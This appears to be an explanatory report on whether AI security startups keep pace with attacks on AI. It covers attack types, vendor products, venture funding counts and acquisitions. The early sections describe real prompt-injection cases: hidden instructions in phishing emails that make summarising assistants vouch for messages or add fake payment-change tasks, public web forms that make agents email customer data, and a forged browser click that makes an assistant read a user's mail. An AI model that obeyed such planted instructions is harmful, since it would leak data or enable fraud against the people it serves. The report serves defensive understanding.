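# Can AI security startups keep up with attacks on AI? Funding, products and the limits of vendor assurance

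## What is being protected, who sells the protection, and what would keeping up mean?

AI security protects AI models, and the applications and agents that companies build on them, from attack. Conventional attackers look for mistakes in code or passwords to steal, but someone attacking an AI system can leave the code alone and tamper with what the model learns or reads. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of such attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces them to the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning. Companies that deploy AI buy protection from startups, in which venture capitalists have invested growing sums, and from the larger security firms that acquire those startups. Most of the firms selling protection are only a few years old.

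A hypothetical wholesaler puts an AI agent in charge of its customer service inbox. An agent is a model that can act through tools, accounts or code as well as answer in text. The wholesaler's agent reads incoming mail, looks up the sender in the customer database and drafts a reply. It handles simple matters, such as a change of address, without human approval. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) argues that this combination of access and power to act makes a model's mistakes exploitable. If the agent misreads an email, it might send a customer's file to a stranger, while a chatbot would only give a silly answer.

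### How attackers reach the agent

The easiest way to attack the wholesaler is to send an email. A language model receives the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and the customer's message as one run of text, with no firm boundary between what it should obey and what it should only read. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by placing instructions in text the model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user's.

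*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a real campaign of this kind, which the security company Barracuda described in October 2026. The sample email looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text that could make an AI assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. Attackers often hide such text in HTML comments, invisible type, encoded data or zero-width characters. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the summarising AI to add a fake task to change a supplier's payment details, so that an employee might wire money to the attacker. Barracuda sells defences against such mail and did not say how widespread the campaign was.

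Attackers can use web forms as well as email. Capsule Security found that they could extract corporate data from agents on two widely sold platforms, Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce, by filling in public forms, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). In the Microsoft case, text in the form could trigger the agent's connected actions and make it email customer data to an outside address, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). Both companies have since fixed the flaws.

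Vassilev and colleagues use "jailbreak" for an attack in which the system's own user gets round restrictions on what the model may produce. If the wholesaler lets customers chat with its agent, one of them may get it to write something abusive or dangerous. A jailbreak can be worded much like an injection, but its victim is the company that set the agent's rules, whereas an injection works against the person using the agent.

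Suppose the wholesaler also fine-tunes its model (trains it further) on two years of support tickets. Anyone who could write a ticket could then add to the training data. Poisoning means planting material in that data to change how the model behaves. In a backdoor attack, the model works normally until a particular pattern appears in its input, and then does what the attacker chose.

Model weights are the numbers set during training that largely determine a model's behaviour. An attacker can copy the file that holds them, or query the model many times and reconstruct some of its details from the answers. Anyone who has the weights can use or sell the model, or fine-tune it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. A wholesaler that runs its own model has to protect the file, while one that rents a model leaves most of that work to the developer.

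Agents are also built from connectors, plug-ins, code libraries and downloaded models. A malicious or carelessly made component can compromise the whole agent, and so can another program running alongside it. In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security showed how a browser extension could hijack Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, an assistant that runs inside the browser. Claude's extension started its built-in tasks in response to a click, without checking that the user had made it. Constantin reports that another extension could forge the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar.

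The agent's credentials are a target too. The wholesaler's agent reaches the customer database with a token, a digital key that lets one service act inside another without a password. In August 2025 thieves stole such tokens from Salesloft Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams. The tokens let them copy records from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers without having to fool a model. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, at first tied the theft to Salesforce, but two days later advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. RH-ISAC's *Salesloft Drift AI Abused for Further Attacks on Salesforce Environments* names the security companies Zscaler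 and Palo Alto Networks among them.

### What vendors sell against these attacks

| Attack | Way in at the wholesaler | Main products against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in an email or web form | Guardrails; limits on the agent's permissions |
| Jailbreak | A customer talks the chatbot out of its rules | Guardrails; red-teaming before launch |
| Poisoned training data | Planted tickets in the fine-tuning data | Scanning of models |
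| Theft of weights | A copied file, or mass querying | Mostly ordinary access control |
| Compromised component | A malicious connector or downloaded model | Scanning of models and components |
| Stolen agent credentials | A token taken from a supplier | Control of agents' identities and permissions |

A guardrail is a filter or monitor, separate from the model, that tries to block harmful inputs, outputs or actions. At the wholesaler, it would sit between the mailbox and the model. It might strip out invisible characters, check the remaining text for phrases that try to override instructions, and inspect the agent's reply before it is sent. These steps all depend on guesses about text, and attackers who study a guardrail can often get past it.

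Red-teaming means authorised attempts to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Researchers at Zenity, which sells a security platform for agents, built a replica of a customer service agent used by the consultancy McKinsey, connected it to a test copy of a Salesforce database and attacked it. They got it to output complete customer records, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. Microsoft, whose platform the agent ran on, later confirmed that the attack no longer worked. A red team can prove that a weakness exists, but finding none doesn't prove that the system is secure, because another team or more time might have uncovered one.

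Scanners check model files and other components for malware, backdoors and signs of tampering before a company installs them. Like antivirus software, they work best on known malicious code. A backdoor in a model's weights is harder to find, because a competent attacker picks a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary use.

Identity and permission products give each agent its own account, with narrow rights that an administrator can withdraw. The wholesaler could let its agent open one customer record at a time, write only to the address on file, and wait for a human before changing payment details. Such limits have become popular because they hold even after an injection has succeeded. When OWASP (2026), a community project whose volunteers and sponsors publish widely used lists of software risks, released that year's Top 10 for large language model applications, the list's founder,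 Steve Wilson, advised assuming that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled". SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the list ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second, and excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than its job requires, third.

Governance software keeps an inventory of a company's agents, logs what they do and applies policies to them. Logs help investigators after an attack, but an inventory alone does not block one. Governance is also the most crowded part of the market. The *AI Security Startups Map*, an online directory from Prompt Security, which itself sells AI security, sorts 466 vendors into 14 overlapping categories. It lists 304 vendors under observability and governance, compared with 237 under guardrails. None of the 14 category descriptions mentions theft of model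 weights.

Prompt Security counts 148 of the 466 vendors as older security companies that repositioned themselves, some without changing their name. The map ranks vendors by how many categories they claim to cover, which Prompt Security calls "a coverage metric, not a quality metric". Platform owners such as Microsoft and Salesforce also protect customers by repairing their own products, but counts of startups don't include this work.

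### AI security and AI for security

AI for security is the use of AI to defend ordinary computer systems. 7AI, for example, sells agents that investigate security alerts on a company's network. ZioSec works in AI security, selling tests of whether a company's AI agents are safe. Both firms appear in *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (Zabelin, 2025), an analysis for the data company PitchBook, in which one startup's chief executive describes the field as having two parts that both attract investment. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile similarly separates securing AI systems from AI-enabled defence, and adds a third category for thwarting attackers who use AI.

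The wholesaler might buy from both firms. If it does, the 7AI agent becomes another agent with access to sensitive systems, and it needs protection too. The overlap also makes funding totals harder to interpret, because a total for "AI cybersecurity" may consist largely of money for products that don't protect the wholesaler's inbox.

### Reading the investment figures

A startup raises money in rounds, selling new shares to investors each time. The seed round comes first, usually when the startup has little more than a team and a prototype. Series A, B and C follow as the company finds customers and grows. The valuation is the price a round implies for the whole company. If investors pay $20 million for a fifth of the shares, the company is worth $80 million before the deal and $100 million after it (the post-money valuation). Only the $20 million is new money the company can spend on engineers.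 A step-up is the rise in valuation from one round to the next. It reflects what investors expect, which may have little to do with how well the product works.

The median is the middle value in a sorted list, and the average is the sum divided by the number of entries. In venture capital the two can differ widely. Zabelin mentions a Series A round of $130 million at 7AI. If four invented rounds of $4 million, $5 million, $6 million and $7 million are added to it, the median of the five is $6 million and the average is $30.4 million. The median describes a typical startup better, while the average shows the effect of a few large rounds. Most funding totals count only disclosed funding, meaning rounds that companies chose to announce. Prompt Security has disclosed funding figures for 326 of its 466 vendors.

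### Who vouches for the product

Assurance is evidence, given to others, that a system or supplier meets a stated standard. Its value depends largely on who produces it. A guardrail vendor may publish its own test results or pay a laboratory to run the tests. Both count as vendor-led assurance, since the vendor picks the laboratory and usually has a say in what it tests. The wholesaler can instead run its own checks, using trial attacks on its agent or a checklist such as OWASP's published criteria for judging red-teaming suppliers. These checks suit its needs better but require skills that a wholesaler seldom has. Independent third-party assurance comes from a body that neither sells the product nor depends on the seller for its fee.

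Familiar names can make these distinctions harder to see. Prompt Security aligns each category on its map with frameworks from OWASP, NIST and the research organisation MITRE. Buyers can learn from this which risk a product addresses, but not how well it does so. Vassilev and colleagues state that naming a commercial product does not imply endorsement by NIST. OWASP accepts sponsorship from companies that sell remedies for the risks on its lists. The lists may be sound, but a sponsor's logo beside them is not evidence that the sponsor's product works.

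### Three measures of keeping up

"Keeping up" can refer to inputs, performance or outcomes. Inputs are the money and skilled people that go into defence, compared with the number of AI systems that need defending. Performance is how often attacks succeed against protected systems. It is usually measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their goal. Outcomes are the incidents and losses that companies suffer, preferably counted per agent in use, since the total will rise with adoption even if each agent becomes safer.

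More money may not lower the attack success rate. A startup can spend it on salespeople, or on a governance dashboard much like its competitors'. Even money spent on defences may not solve the problem. Mascellino reports that Barracuda itself concluded that no single control would stop every variation of the hidden instructions. Attackers also respond to defences, so a product that was effective last year may need more work just to do as well this year.

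A lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents either. If a guardrail cuts the rate from 10% to 2% while attempts grow from 1,000 to 10,000, successful attacks double from 100 to 200. Attackers can also keep trying, since sending another email takes almost no effort. An attacker with a 1% chance on each independent try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Losses also depend on what the agent can reach, and some attackers avoid the tested route altogether. For example, a prompt filter would not have protected Drift's customers once the thieves had the tokens.

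A low count of incidents does not show that defences are strong, either. Attackers may still find older methods easier, or victims may not recognise what happened. If a hidden instruction leads the wholesaler's agent to mark a fraudulent invoice as urgent and a clerk pays it, the company will probably record an ordinary payment fraud. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes a similar gap in OWASP's 2026 list, whose compilers compared practitioners' judgement with a large body of incident reports. The two matched closely on disclosure of sensitive information but not on prompt injection, and the incident reports alone cannot show whether the practitioners were too worried or the reports were incomplete.

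## How much venture money goes into AI security, and what do the totals count?

Venture investors put either $8.5 billion or $414 million into AI security startups in 2024 and 2025, depending on the definition. Both figures come from Software Strategies Blog's *AI Security market 2025 funding data, top startups, and the ServiceNow factor*, which used data from Crunchbase, a startup database. The $8.5 billion went to 175 "AI security" firms that raised a Series A, B or C round in those two years. Only 13 of them specialise in protecting AI systems, language models and agents, and those 13 raised $414 million, or 4.9% of the total.

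Most of the other firms defend ordinary computer systems. Network security companies raised $1.9 billion, and companies that detect threats or automate the work of security analysts raised $1.2 billion, including 7AI's $130 million. Six companies that manage access rights raised $990 million, including Saviynt's $700 million. The $8.5 billion total is about twenty times the amount raised for protecting AI.

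Even the $414 million is slightly too high, because it includes companies that protect people from AI rather than protecting AI itself. Of the six firms the blog names, out of 13, GetReal Security detects deepfakes and Jericho Security trains employees to recognise attacks written with AI. Without their $32.5 million, the total is $381.5 million. About a quarter of that came from a single $100 million round at Noma Security, which protects models and agents. But the analysis leaves out seed rounds, so it misses the youngest companies in this new field.

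The broad total nearly tripled, from $2.16 billion in 2024 to $6.34 billion in 2025. Saviynt's round accounts for about a sixth of the increase. The blog gives no yearly figures for the 13 specialists, so their funding may have grown much faster or much more slowly than the total.

### Labels that change the answer

*$3.6 Billion in Crunchbase funding, $96 Billion in M&A* (2026), published on the same blog in March, instead adds up everything that ten "agentic AI security" startups had raised since they were founded. About $2.8 billion of the $3.6 billion went to Saviynt and to Cyera, which finds and protects sensitive company data. Several others use agents to do security work. Four of the ten mainly protect AI: Noma, WitnessAI, Runlayer and Helmet Security. Together they had raised $237.5 million, less than 7% of the total.

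Cyera is hard to classify. Whiting (2026), in *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In September 2026*, presents it as an AI security company but describes its product as a data security platform that looks for exposed data and prevents leaks. Cyera's chief executive says customers want to know what their agents can see and do. That is a fair argument for including it, since an agent that can't reach a customer file can't leak it after a prompt injection. But including it greatly changes the total, because Cyera raised $1.4 billion in 2026 alone, more than three times what the 13 specialists combined raised in two years.

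The label "agentic AI security" can also cover companies that use AI for security work, not just those that protect AI agents. Software Strategies Blog counted $392 million in new funding for six "agentic AI security" companies in about two weeks around the RSA Conference, a large security trade event, in March 2026. XBOW and RunSybil use AI to carry out authorised attacks on their customers' systems, and Surf AI and Qevlar AI use agents to help security teams. Oasis Security, which raised $120 million, comes closest to protecting agents, because it manages the accounts and access rights of software, including agents.

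Funding to address a single weakness can be very small. By March 2026, four startups specialising in security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, had disclosed about $40 million in funding between them. Operant AI raised a third of that in 2024, before it turned to MCP.

PitchBook, which sells data and research on private companies to investors, has a figure that seems very different. Zabelin found that companies building AI-driven cybersecurity tools accounted for 50.5% of the world's cybersecurity venture deals in 2025. This is a share of deals, so a $2 million seed round counts as much as Saviynt's $700 million. It also includes AI for security, because it counts companies that build their products with AI, whatever those products protect.

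Founders also have a financial reason to describe their products as AI. Zabelin found that in 2025 the median funding round was larger at AI cybersecurity companies than at other cybersecurity companies, by 17.5% at the seed stage and 163.9% at the late "venture growth" stage. Some of that gap may reflect better products or higher computing costs rather than the label.

Seed totals have the same weakness. Crunchbase's figure of $855 million for AI-focused seed rounds in cybersecurity is about twice the specialists' $414 million, but "AI-focused" can describe either what a product protects or how it works. *Introducing Cylake* (Chandna, 2026) announced a $45 million seed round led by the venture firm Greylock, where Chandna is a partner. Cylake is building "AI-native cybersecurity" for customers that must keep full control of their data, a description that does not mention protecting AI.

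### Are more startups choosing AI security?

The investment firm DataTribe publishes a more useful series, which uses PitchBook data to sort US cybersecurity seed deals by what each company does. AI security has its own category, separate from companies that use AI to run security operations. DataTribe invests in early-stage cybersecurity companies, so it benefits when the field looks promising, but its recent reports also include unwelcome news.

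In the second quarter of 2026, AI security was the largest category of cybersecurity seed deals, with close to a quarter of the total. All but one of the AI security companies were securing agents, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026). AI security's share passed one in three in the third quarter, according to Zorz's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026). Over the same period, the number of cybersecurity seed deals fell slightly for two quarters in a row, while seed deals across all industries reached their highest level in about three years.

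The number of AI security seed deals probably rose, even though there were fewer cybersecurity seed deals overall. If cybersecurity seed deals had dropped from 60 to 57 while the AI security share rose from 25% to 34%, the number of AI security deals would have risen from 15 to 19. The total would have had to fall by about a quarter to keep that number flat, but DataTribe describes only a slight dip, which it says may be ordinary variation between quarters.

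Founders seem to be following their customers' budgets. DataTribe compared 98 cybersecurity startups that raised seed rounds in 2025 with what companies planned to spend on security in 2026, and AI ranked first in both. But according to Help Net Security's *Cyber valuations climb as capital concentrates, AI security expands*, the startups fell into two groups, one protecting AI and the other using it to automate security work. A company that budgets more for "AI" in security may want either kind of product.

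Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Market Review Q1 2026* (2026) gives a lower share across all funding stages. The firm, which advises security companies on raising money and selling themselves, counted 37 AI security financings among 211 cybersecurity rounds in the first quarter, or 17.5%. A young field should have a larger share of seed rounds than of later ones, which would fit DataTribe's higher figures, though the two firms may define the category differently.

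### Adding up the rounds of 2026

Another way to update the $414 million is to add up the large rounds that companies protecting AI or agents have announced since then. Straiker, which finds, tests and protects companies' agents, raised $64 million in June (Dina, 2026, *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents*). Neo raised $100 million in July (Gerut, 2026, *Neo raises $100 million to hunt the zombie AI agents*), and Zenity raised $125 million in August (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Israeli startup Zenity bags $125M in funding to build the security layer*). Rein Security raised $25 million in October (Wheatley, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*). With reported rounds of $100 million at HiddenLayer and $50 million at AIR, the six rounds total $464 million.

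The $464 million total for AI security startups in part of 2026 is not directly comparable with the $414 million total for the previous two years, which includes only Series A, B and C rounds. The 2026 total includes Neo's $100 million, which combined a seed round with a Series A, according to the data company Synaptic, so the seed portion should be excluded. It also omits two rounds that should count, a $58 million Series B at WitnessAI in January and a $30 million Series A at Runlayer in June.

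For 2026, the rounds at Straiker, WitnessAI and Runlayer give a firm minimum of $152 million. The rounds at Zenity, HiddenLayer, AIR and Rein would add up to $300 million if all four fall within Series A to C, and Neo's Series A would add more. The 13 specialists together raised an average of $207 million a year in 2024 and 2025. If only Zenity's round qualifies, the 2026 total is already $277 million, so funding has very probably grown. It may have at least doubled, but a handful of headlines is too little evidence to establish that.

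A list of headlines also favours large rounds. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported an $11 million round in May for White Circle, which sells a platform for controlling AI. Dozens of rounds that size could change the total without getting much news coverage. A database search like the one behind the $414 million figure would pick up many of them.

### Why the first count is usually too low

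Databases also have gaps, especially for recent months. In spring 2026 Crunchbase reported that cybersecurity and privacy startups had raised $4.9 billion in the first quarter, in an article that survives as CryptoRank's *Cybersecurity Funding Holds Up At Robust Levels* (2026). Crunchbase's July article, *So Far, 2026 Is A Solid Year For Cybersecurity Startup Funding* (2026), gives $10.6 billion for the first half and $4.4 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $6.2 billion for the first. It also puts the second quarter about 30% below the first, which implies $6.3 billion. Crunchbase's first-quarter total had therefore grown by about $1.3 billion, or 27%, since the spring article.

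Late reporting explains at least some of this. A startup may close a round in March but not announce it until June, when it is ready to show its product. Once the database learns of the deal, it can add the money to the first-quarter total. Crunchbase warns in its global report on the quarter, carried by CryptoRank (2026), that these delays are longest for the earliest stages and that seed totals rise significantly after a quarter ends. Carta, which sells software for recording who owns a company's shares, sees the same delay. *The venture market shifted in the first half of the year* (Neville, 2026) notes that companies would keep recording second-quarter deals for weeks.

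But seed rounds reported late can hardly account for all $1.3 billion. At $5 million each, it would take 260, and Crunchbase's first count found just under 200 rounds of every kind. Neither article explains the change, but some larger rounds must also have been reported late, or Crunchbase must have moved more companies into its security and privacy categories.

The same thing happened a year earlier. Crunchbase first put funding in the second quarter of 2025 at $4.9 billion, according to CryptoRank's *Cybersecurity Funding Surged Higher In Q2* (2025), but the 30% fall "from year-ago levels" in the July 2026 article implies about $6.3 billion. The figure for the first quarter of 2025 rose from $2.7 billion in Metinko (2025), *Cybersecurity Funding Ticks Up Despite Slow Deal Flow*, to $4.5 billion three months later, but the category had also expanded from cybersecurity startups to include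 privacy startups.

Funding probably fell in the second quarter of 2026, but by much less than the 30% that Crunchbase reported. That figure compares a new, incomplete count with older counts that already include these revisions. The first count for the quarter was $4.4 billion, about 10% below the first counts of $4.9 billion for both the previous quarter and the same quarter a year earlier.

Firms that track funding also report different totals for the same quarter. The table adds two more counts of cybersecurity funding in the first quarter of 2026, from PitchBook's quarterly report on cybersecurity investment (2026) and Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Financing Surges 33% Year-Over-Year to $3.8B in Q1 2026* (2026).

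| Compiler | What it sells | Total for Q1 2026 | Number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase, first count | Access to a startup database | $4.9 billion | Just under 200 |
| Crunchbase, implied in July | Access to a startup database | About $6.2 billion | Not given |
| PitchBook | Data and research for investors | $5 billion | Fewest since 2018 |
| Momentum Cyber | Advice on fundraising and company sales | $3.8 billion | 211 |

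Momentum Cyber's headline describes a surge, while PitchBook reports the fewest deals in eight years. Both can be right, because Momentum Cyber is describing dollars and PitchBook is counting deals. All of these companies have customers interested in a lively market. That may influence which number goes in the headline, but it is no reason to think the companies invent numbers.

Counts for a whole year vary even more. Pinpoint Search Group, which recruits staff for cybersecurity companies, put 2025 funding at almost $14 billion, below the 2021 peak of $20.6 billion, according to Webull's *Billions Back in Play*. Pinpoint found 30 rounds above $100 million and said they made up 8% of all rounds, which implies about 375 in total. The Trident Radar newsletter's *2025 Cyber Funding Roundup* counted 1,170 venture deals in the same year, including 228 places on accelerator programmes in which no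 money changed hands. Leaving those out still gives 942 deals, two and a half times Pinpoint's implied total.

Some totals include money from investors other than venture capital firms. Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Deals Fall 28% as Investment Climbs to $22.3 Billion* (2026) reports a total of $22.3 billion for the first half of 2026 from the data company S&P Global, more than double Crunchbase's $10.6 billion. S&P's total also includes private equity. Private equity investors often buy whole, established companies. The money from such a purchase goes mostly to the previous owners, and the company may get no new money to spend on engineers.

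### A few large rounds

The 30 largest rounds in Pinpoint's count took nearly half of the money invested in cybersecurity in 2025, according to SecurityWeek (2026). That works out at roughly $230 million per round, compared with about $20 million for the other 345 or so. Software Strategies Blog found a similar concentration among its 175 firms, with the 18 that raised at least $100 million taking 40% of the total.

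Venture capital as a whole has become even more concentrated in large deals. Axios (2026), using data from PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association, reported that US companies raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in any previous full year, and that over 81% of it went into deals of $100 million or more. DataTribe's managing director, Leo Scott, said the gap between the amount invested and the number of companies receiving it was the widest in eight years of tracking the market.

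A funding total depends heavily on a few decisions by a few investors, so it can rise while most startups see no benefit, and one postponed deal can turn a record quarter into a poor one. In the blog's data, the median Series A round was $20 million and the average was $28 million. At Series C, the median was $85 million and the average was $119 million.

Some investors now make very large seed investments. SecurityWeek reported a $100 million seed round in June 2026 for Ent, whose product tries to judge what users and agents intend to do before they take a risky action. That is more than the median Series C round in the blog's data. Oak, which manages the identities of people, machines and agents, raised a $60 million seed round in July, and one of its founders had already sold three companies. Stage labels are therefore a poor guide to a company's size, and an analysis that leaves out seed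 rounds can miss some of the largest investments.

### From seed to Series A

For founders without such a record, the next round is getting harder to reach. DataTribe found that in the third quarter of 2026 the median US startup raising a Series A was valued, before the new investment, at nearly 4.6 times the median startup raising a seed round, up from less than three times at the end of 2024. Lower seed valuations account for part of the change, but a startup still has to increase its valuation by a larger multiple between the two rounds.

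Investors also expect more sales before they will pay that price. Zorz reports an old rule of thumb that a startup needed about $1 million in annual recurring revenue from subscriptions before raising a Series A. DataTribe now puts the figure for a strong round closer to $3 million. If each customer pays $100,000 a year, a guardrail startup needs about 30 customers instead of ten. Startups that do raise a Series A typically receive more money than before, as the median US round grew from $13.7 million in 2025 to $17.4 million in the first three quarters of 2026.

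The number of Series A deals has hardly changed since early 2025, while the number of seeded startups has grown. These figures cover all industries, but AI security companies have good reason to worry, since they make up a growing share of cybersecurity's seed deals and many sell similar products to the same customers. Companies that can't raise again will have to live on their revenue, find a buyer or close. The Trident Radar counted 190 shutdowns among cybersecurity companies in 2025.

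A higher bar for recurring revenue may not remove weak products, because revenue measures how well a company sells. A guardrail that attackers can easily get past may still sell well to customers who can't test it. A startup with 18 months of money and a sales target may also make its next hire in sales when its detection model needs the work more.

### Has the fall in AI shares reached startups?

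AI-related shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, with the worst losses in November. It is too early to tell whether private investors have pulled back as a result. DataTribe's latest figures stop at the end of September. Whiting (2026), in *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In October 2026*, still described AI and cloud security as popular with venture investors, and listed rounds at Upwind Security, Armadin, Rein and two younger security startups. But investors and founders usually agree terms weeks or months before announcing a deal, so October's announcements reflect how investors felt in the summer.

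AI companies' share of the world's venture funding had fallen before share prices did, from 80% in the first quarter of 2026, by Crunchbase's count, to almost two thirds in the third, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). The drop is weak evidence about demand for guardrails, because one or two giant rounds at AI laboratories can move the figure by many percentage points, and the timing of those rounds has little to do with that demand.

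If the fall does reach private companies, it will probably appear first in large, late rounds. Investors in those rounds often base the price on similar public companies, and they hope to sell their shares within a few years. Seed investors expect to wait much longer. AI security startups are mostly young, which may protect them for a while. But many rely on the hope of being bought by a larger company, and a buyer whose own shares have fallen has less to pay with.

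The first counts for the last quarter of 2026 will arrive in January. They will almost certainly be too low, for the same reasons Crunchbase's earlier counts were. Anyone who compares them with the revised totals for earlier quarters will find a drop, even if investors have not changed their behaviour.

### Compared with the money going into AI

Cybersecurity funding is small compared with investment in AI. Startups of all kinds raised $510 billion in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026), which used Crunchbase's data. All cybersecurity and privacy startups together raised $10.6 billion, about a twentieth of what those two companies raised. In the second quarter Anthropic alone raised $65 billion, according to KPMG's *Global VC investment reaches US$560.4 billion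 at mid-year* (2026). The 13 AI security specialists had raised 0.6% of that amount in two years.

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, counted about $50 billion more venture funding for the half-year than Crunchbase did. That gap is nearly five times Crunchbase's total for cybersecurity, so precise ratios of cybersecurity funding to all venture funding mean little, although the overall total is clearly much larger.

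AI is not necessarily underprotected by the same proportion. AI laboratories spend much of their money on chips, and a model trained on twice as many chips does not need twice as many guardrails. A security company can sell the same filter to thousands of customers at little extra cost. Comparing a venture round with another company's spending in a single year can also mislead, because the round may have to last two or three years.

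Venture totals also leave out most of the people working on the problem. The $414 million excludes platform owners' repairs, the work of the AI laboratories' own security teams, and the products that large security companies develop out of their revenue.

Customer spending on security is a better comparison than investment in startups, but its labels are just as confusing. Gartner, which sells research to technology buyers, estimates that "AI cybersecurity" spending reached about $26 billion in 2025, according to Software Strategies Blog. That is more than 60 times what the 13 specialists raised in two years. Gartner also has a separate, larger category called "AI-amplified security", and buyers can't tell from the names alone how much of either category is spent on protecting AI.

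According to Zabelin, PitchBook expects AI to add about $150 billion to global cloud spending by 2028, and thinks this could create $15 billion to $18 billion of extra demand for products that protect AI infrastructure. In this rough forecast, the extra demand would equal 10% to 12% of the added cloud spending, far above any ratio based on venture rounds.

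## Why are AI security startups bought so quickly, and does that help their customers?

Large security companies spent far more on buying AI security startups in 2024 and 2025 than venture investors seem to have put into them. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, an analysis from a firm that advises technology buyers, lists eight purchases that add up to a little over $2.5 billion. The 13 specialists that Software Strategies Blog counted raised $414 million, excluding seed rounds, in the same two years. But a purchase price, unlike venture money, goes mostly to the startup's shareholders.

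The table gives the month each buyer announced its deal. Prices for 2024 and 2025 come from Forrester, except for CalypsoAI's, which F5 disclosed when it bought the company. Forrester marks its figure for Robust Intelligence as an estimate. CrowdStrike did not disclose the prices of Fiddler and Dreadnode, and *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for both.

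| Announced | Startup | Main product | Buyer | Price | Basis of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Robust Intelligence | Testing of models | Cisco | About $500 million | Estimated |
| April 2025 | Protect AI | Scanning of models | Palo Alto Networks | $650 million | Reported |
| May 2025 | Apex Security | Managing risks from AI use | Tenable | About $105 million | Reported |
| August 2025 | Prompt Security | Monitoring of AI use | SentinelOne | About $250 million | Reported |
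| September 2025 | Aim Security | Governance of AI use | Cato Networks | $300–350 million | Reported |
| September 2025 | CalypsoAI | Guardrails | F5 | $180 million | Disclosed |
| September 2025 | Lakera | Guardrails | Check Point | About $300 million | Reported |
| September 2025 | Pangea | Guardrails | CrowdStrike | $260 million | Reported |
| November 2025 | SPLX | Red-teaming | Zscaler | Not disclosed | – |
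| March 2026 | Promptfoo | Red-teaming | OpenAI | Not disclosed | – |
| August 2026 | Virtue AI | Guardrails and testing | Fortinet | No confirmed price | – |
| November 2026 | Fiddler | Monitoring of agents | CrowdStrike | $400 million | Reported |
| November 2026 | Dreadnode | Red-teaming | CrowdStrike | $95 million | Reported |
| December 2026 | Zenity | Agent security | F5 | About $700 million | Disclosed |

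Most AI security startups have not found a buyer. SecurityWeek tracked 426 mergers and acquisitions in cybersecurity in 2025, and 13 of them involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024. Prompt Security's directory has 466 vendors, so even if acquisitions became much more frequent, most of these vendors would remain independent for years.

Some of the startups in the table agreed to a sale soon after a funding round. OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo about eight months after the startup's Series A, and F5 agreed to buy Zenity four months after its Series C. Not all the startups were especially young, however. CalypsoAI started in 2018, seven years before its sale.

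### Zenity's four months

Former Microsoft employees Ben Kliger and Michael Bargury founded Zenity in 2021. Its software finds the AI agents on a company's network and records which tools and data each one can reach. It then checks each action against the customer's rules and can block the action or shut down the agent. For example, it might flag an agent that can change a database but only needs to read it (Deutscher, 2026, *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*).

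On 3 August 2026 Zenity announced its $125 million Series C. It planned to spend the money on expanding abroad, developing products and enlarging its research team, according to its announcement, *Zenity Raises $125 Million* (2026), published by its investor Intel Capital. Zenity said it had tripled its revenue in each of the past two years. On 3 December it agreed to sell itself to F5, which makes software and equipment that direct and secure network traffic.

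Reports of the price differ. F5's filing with US regulators gives about $700 million, according to InsiderPost's *F5 to acquire Zenity for $700 million* (2026), while Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) reports $750 million in cash and $150 million in F5 shares. The $700 million is a "cash-free, debt-free" price, which covers the business alone, so F5 would normally pay extra for any cash Zenity still has. F5 will also provide additional shares to help retain employees, according to EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026). Those two items could explain the whole difference, so $700 million is the better figure for the value of the business. It is 40% above the $500 million at which investors had valued Zenity in August.

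F5 bought CalypsoAI, a startup that protects AI, in September 2025 for more than four times the funding the startup had raised, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025). In 2026, F5 also bought SurePath AI and launched its own AI security platform, as Security World Market's *F5 acquires SurePath AI and launches AI Security Platform* reports.

To explain why F5 needed another purchase, its chief product officer, Kunal Anand, gave the example of a prompt injection in a calendar invitation that makes an agent hand over files and passwords. "A perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action," Anand wrote, as quoted by Otto (2026) in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*. The agent has permission to take each step, so a product that only inspects traffic may not detect the attack.

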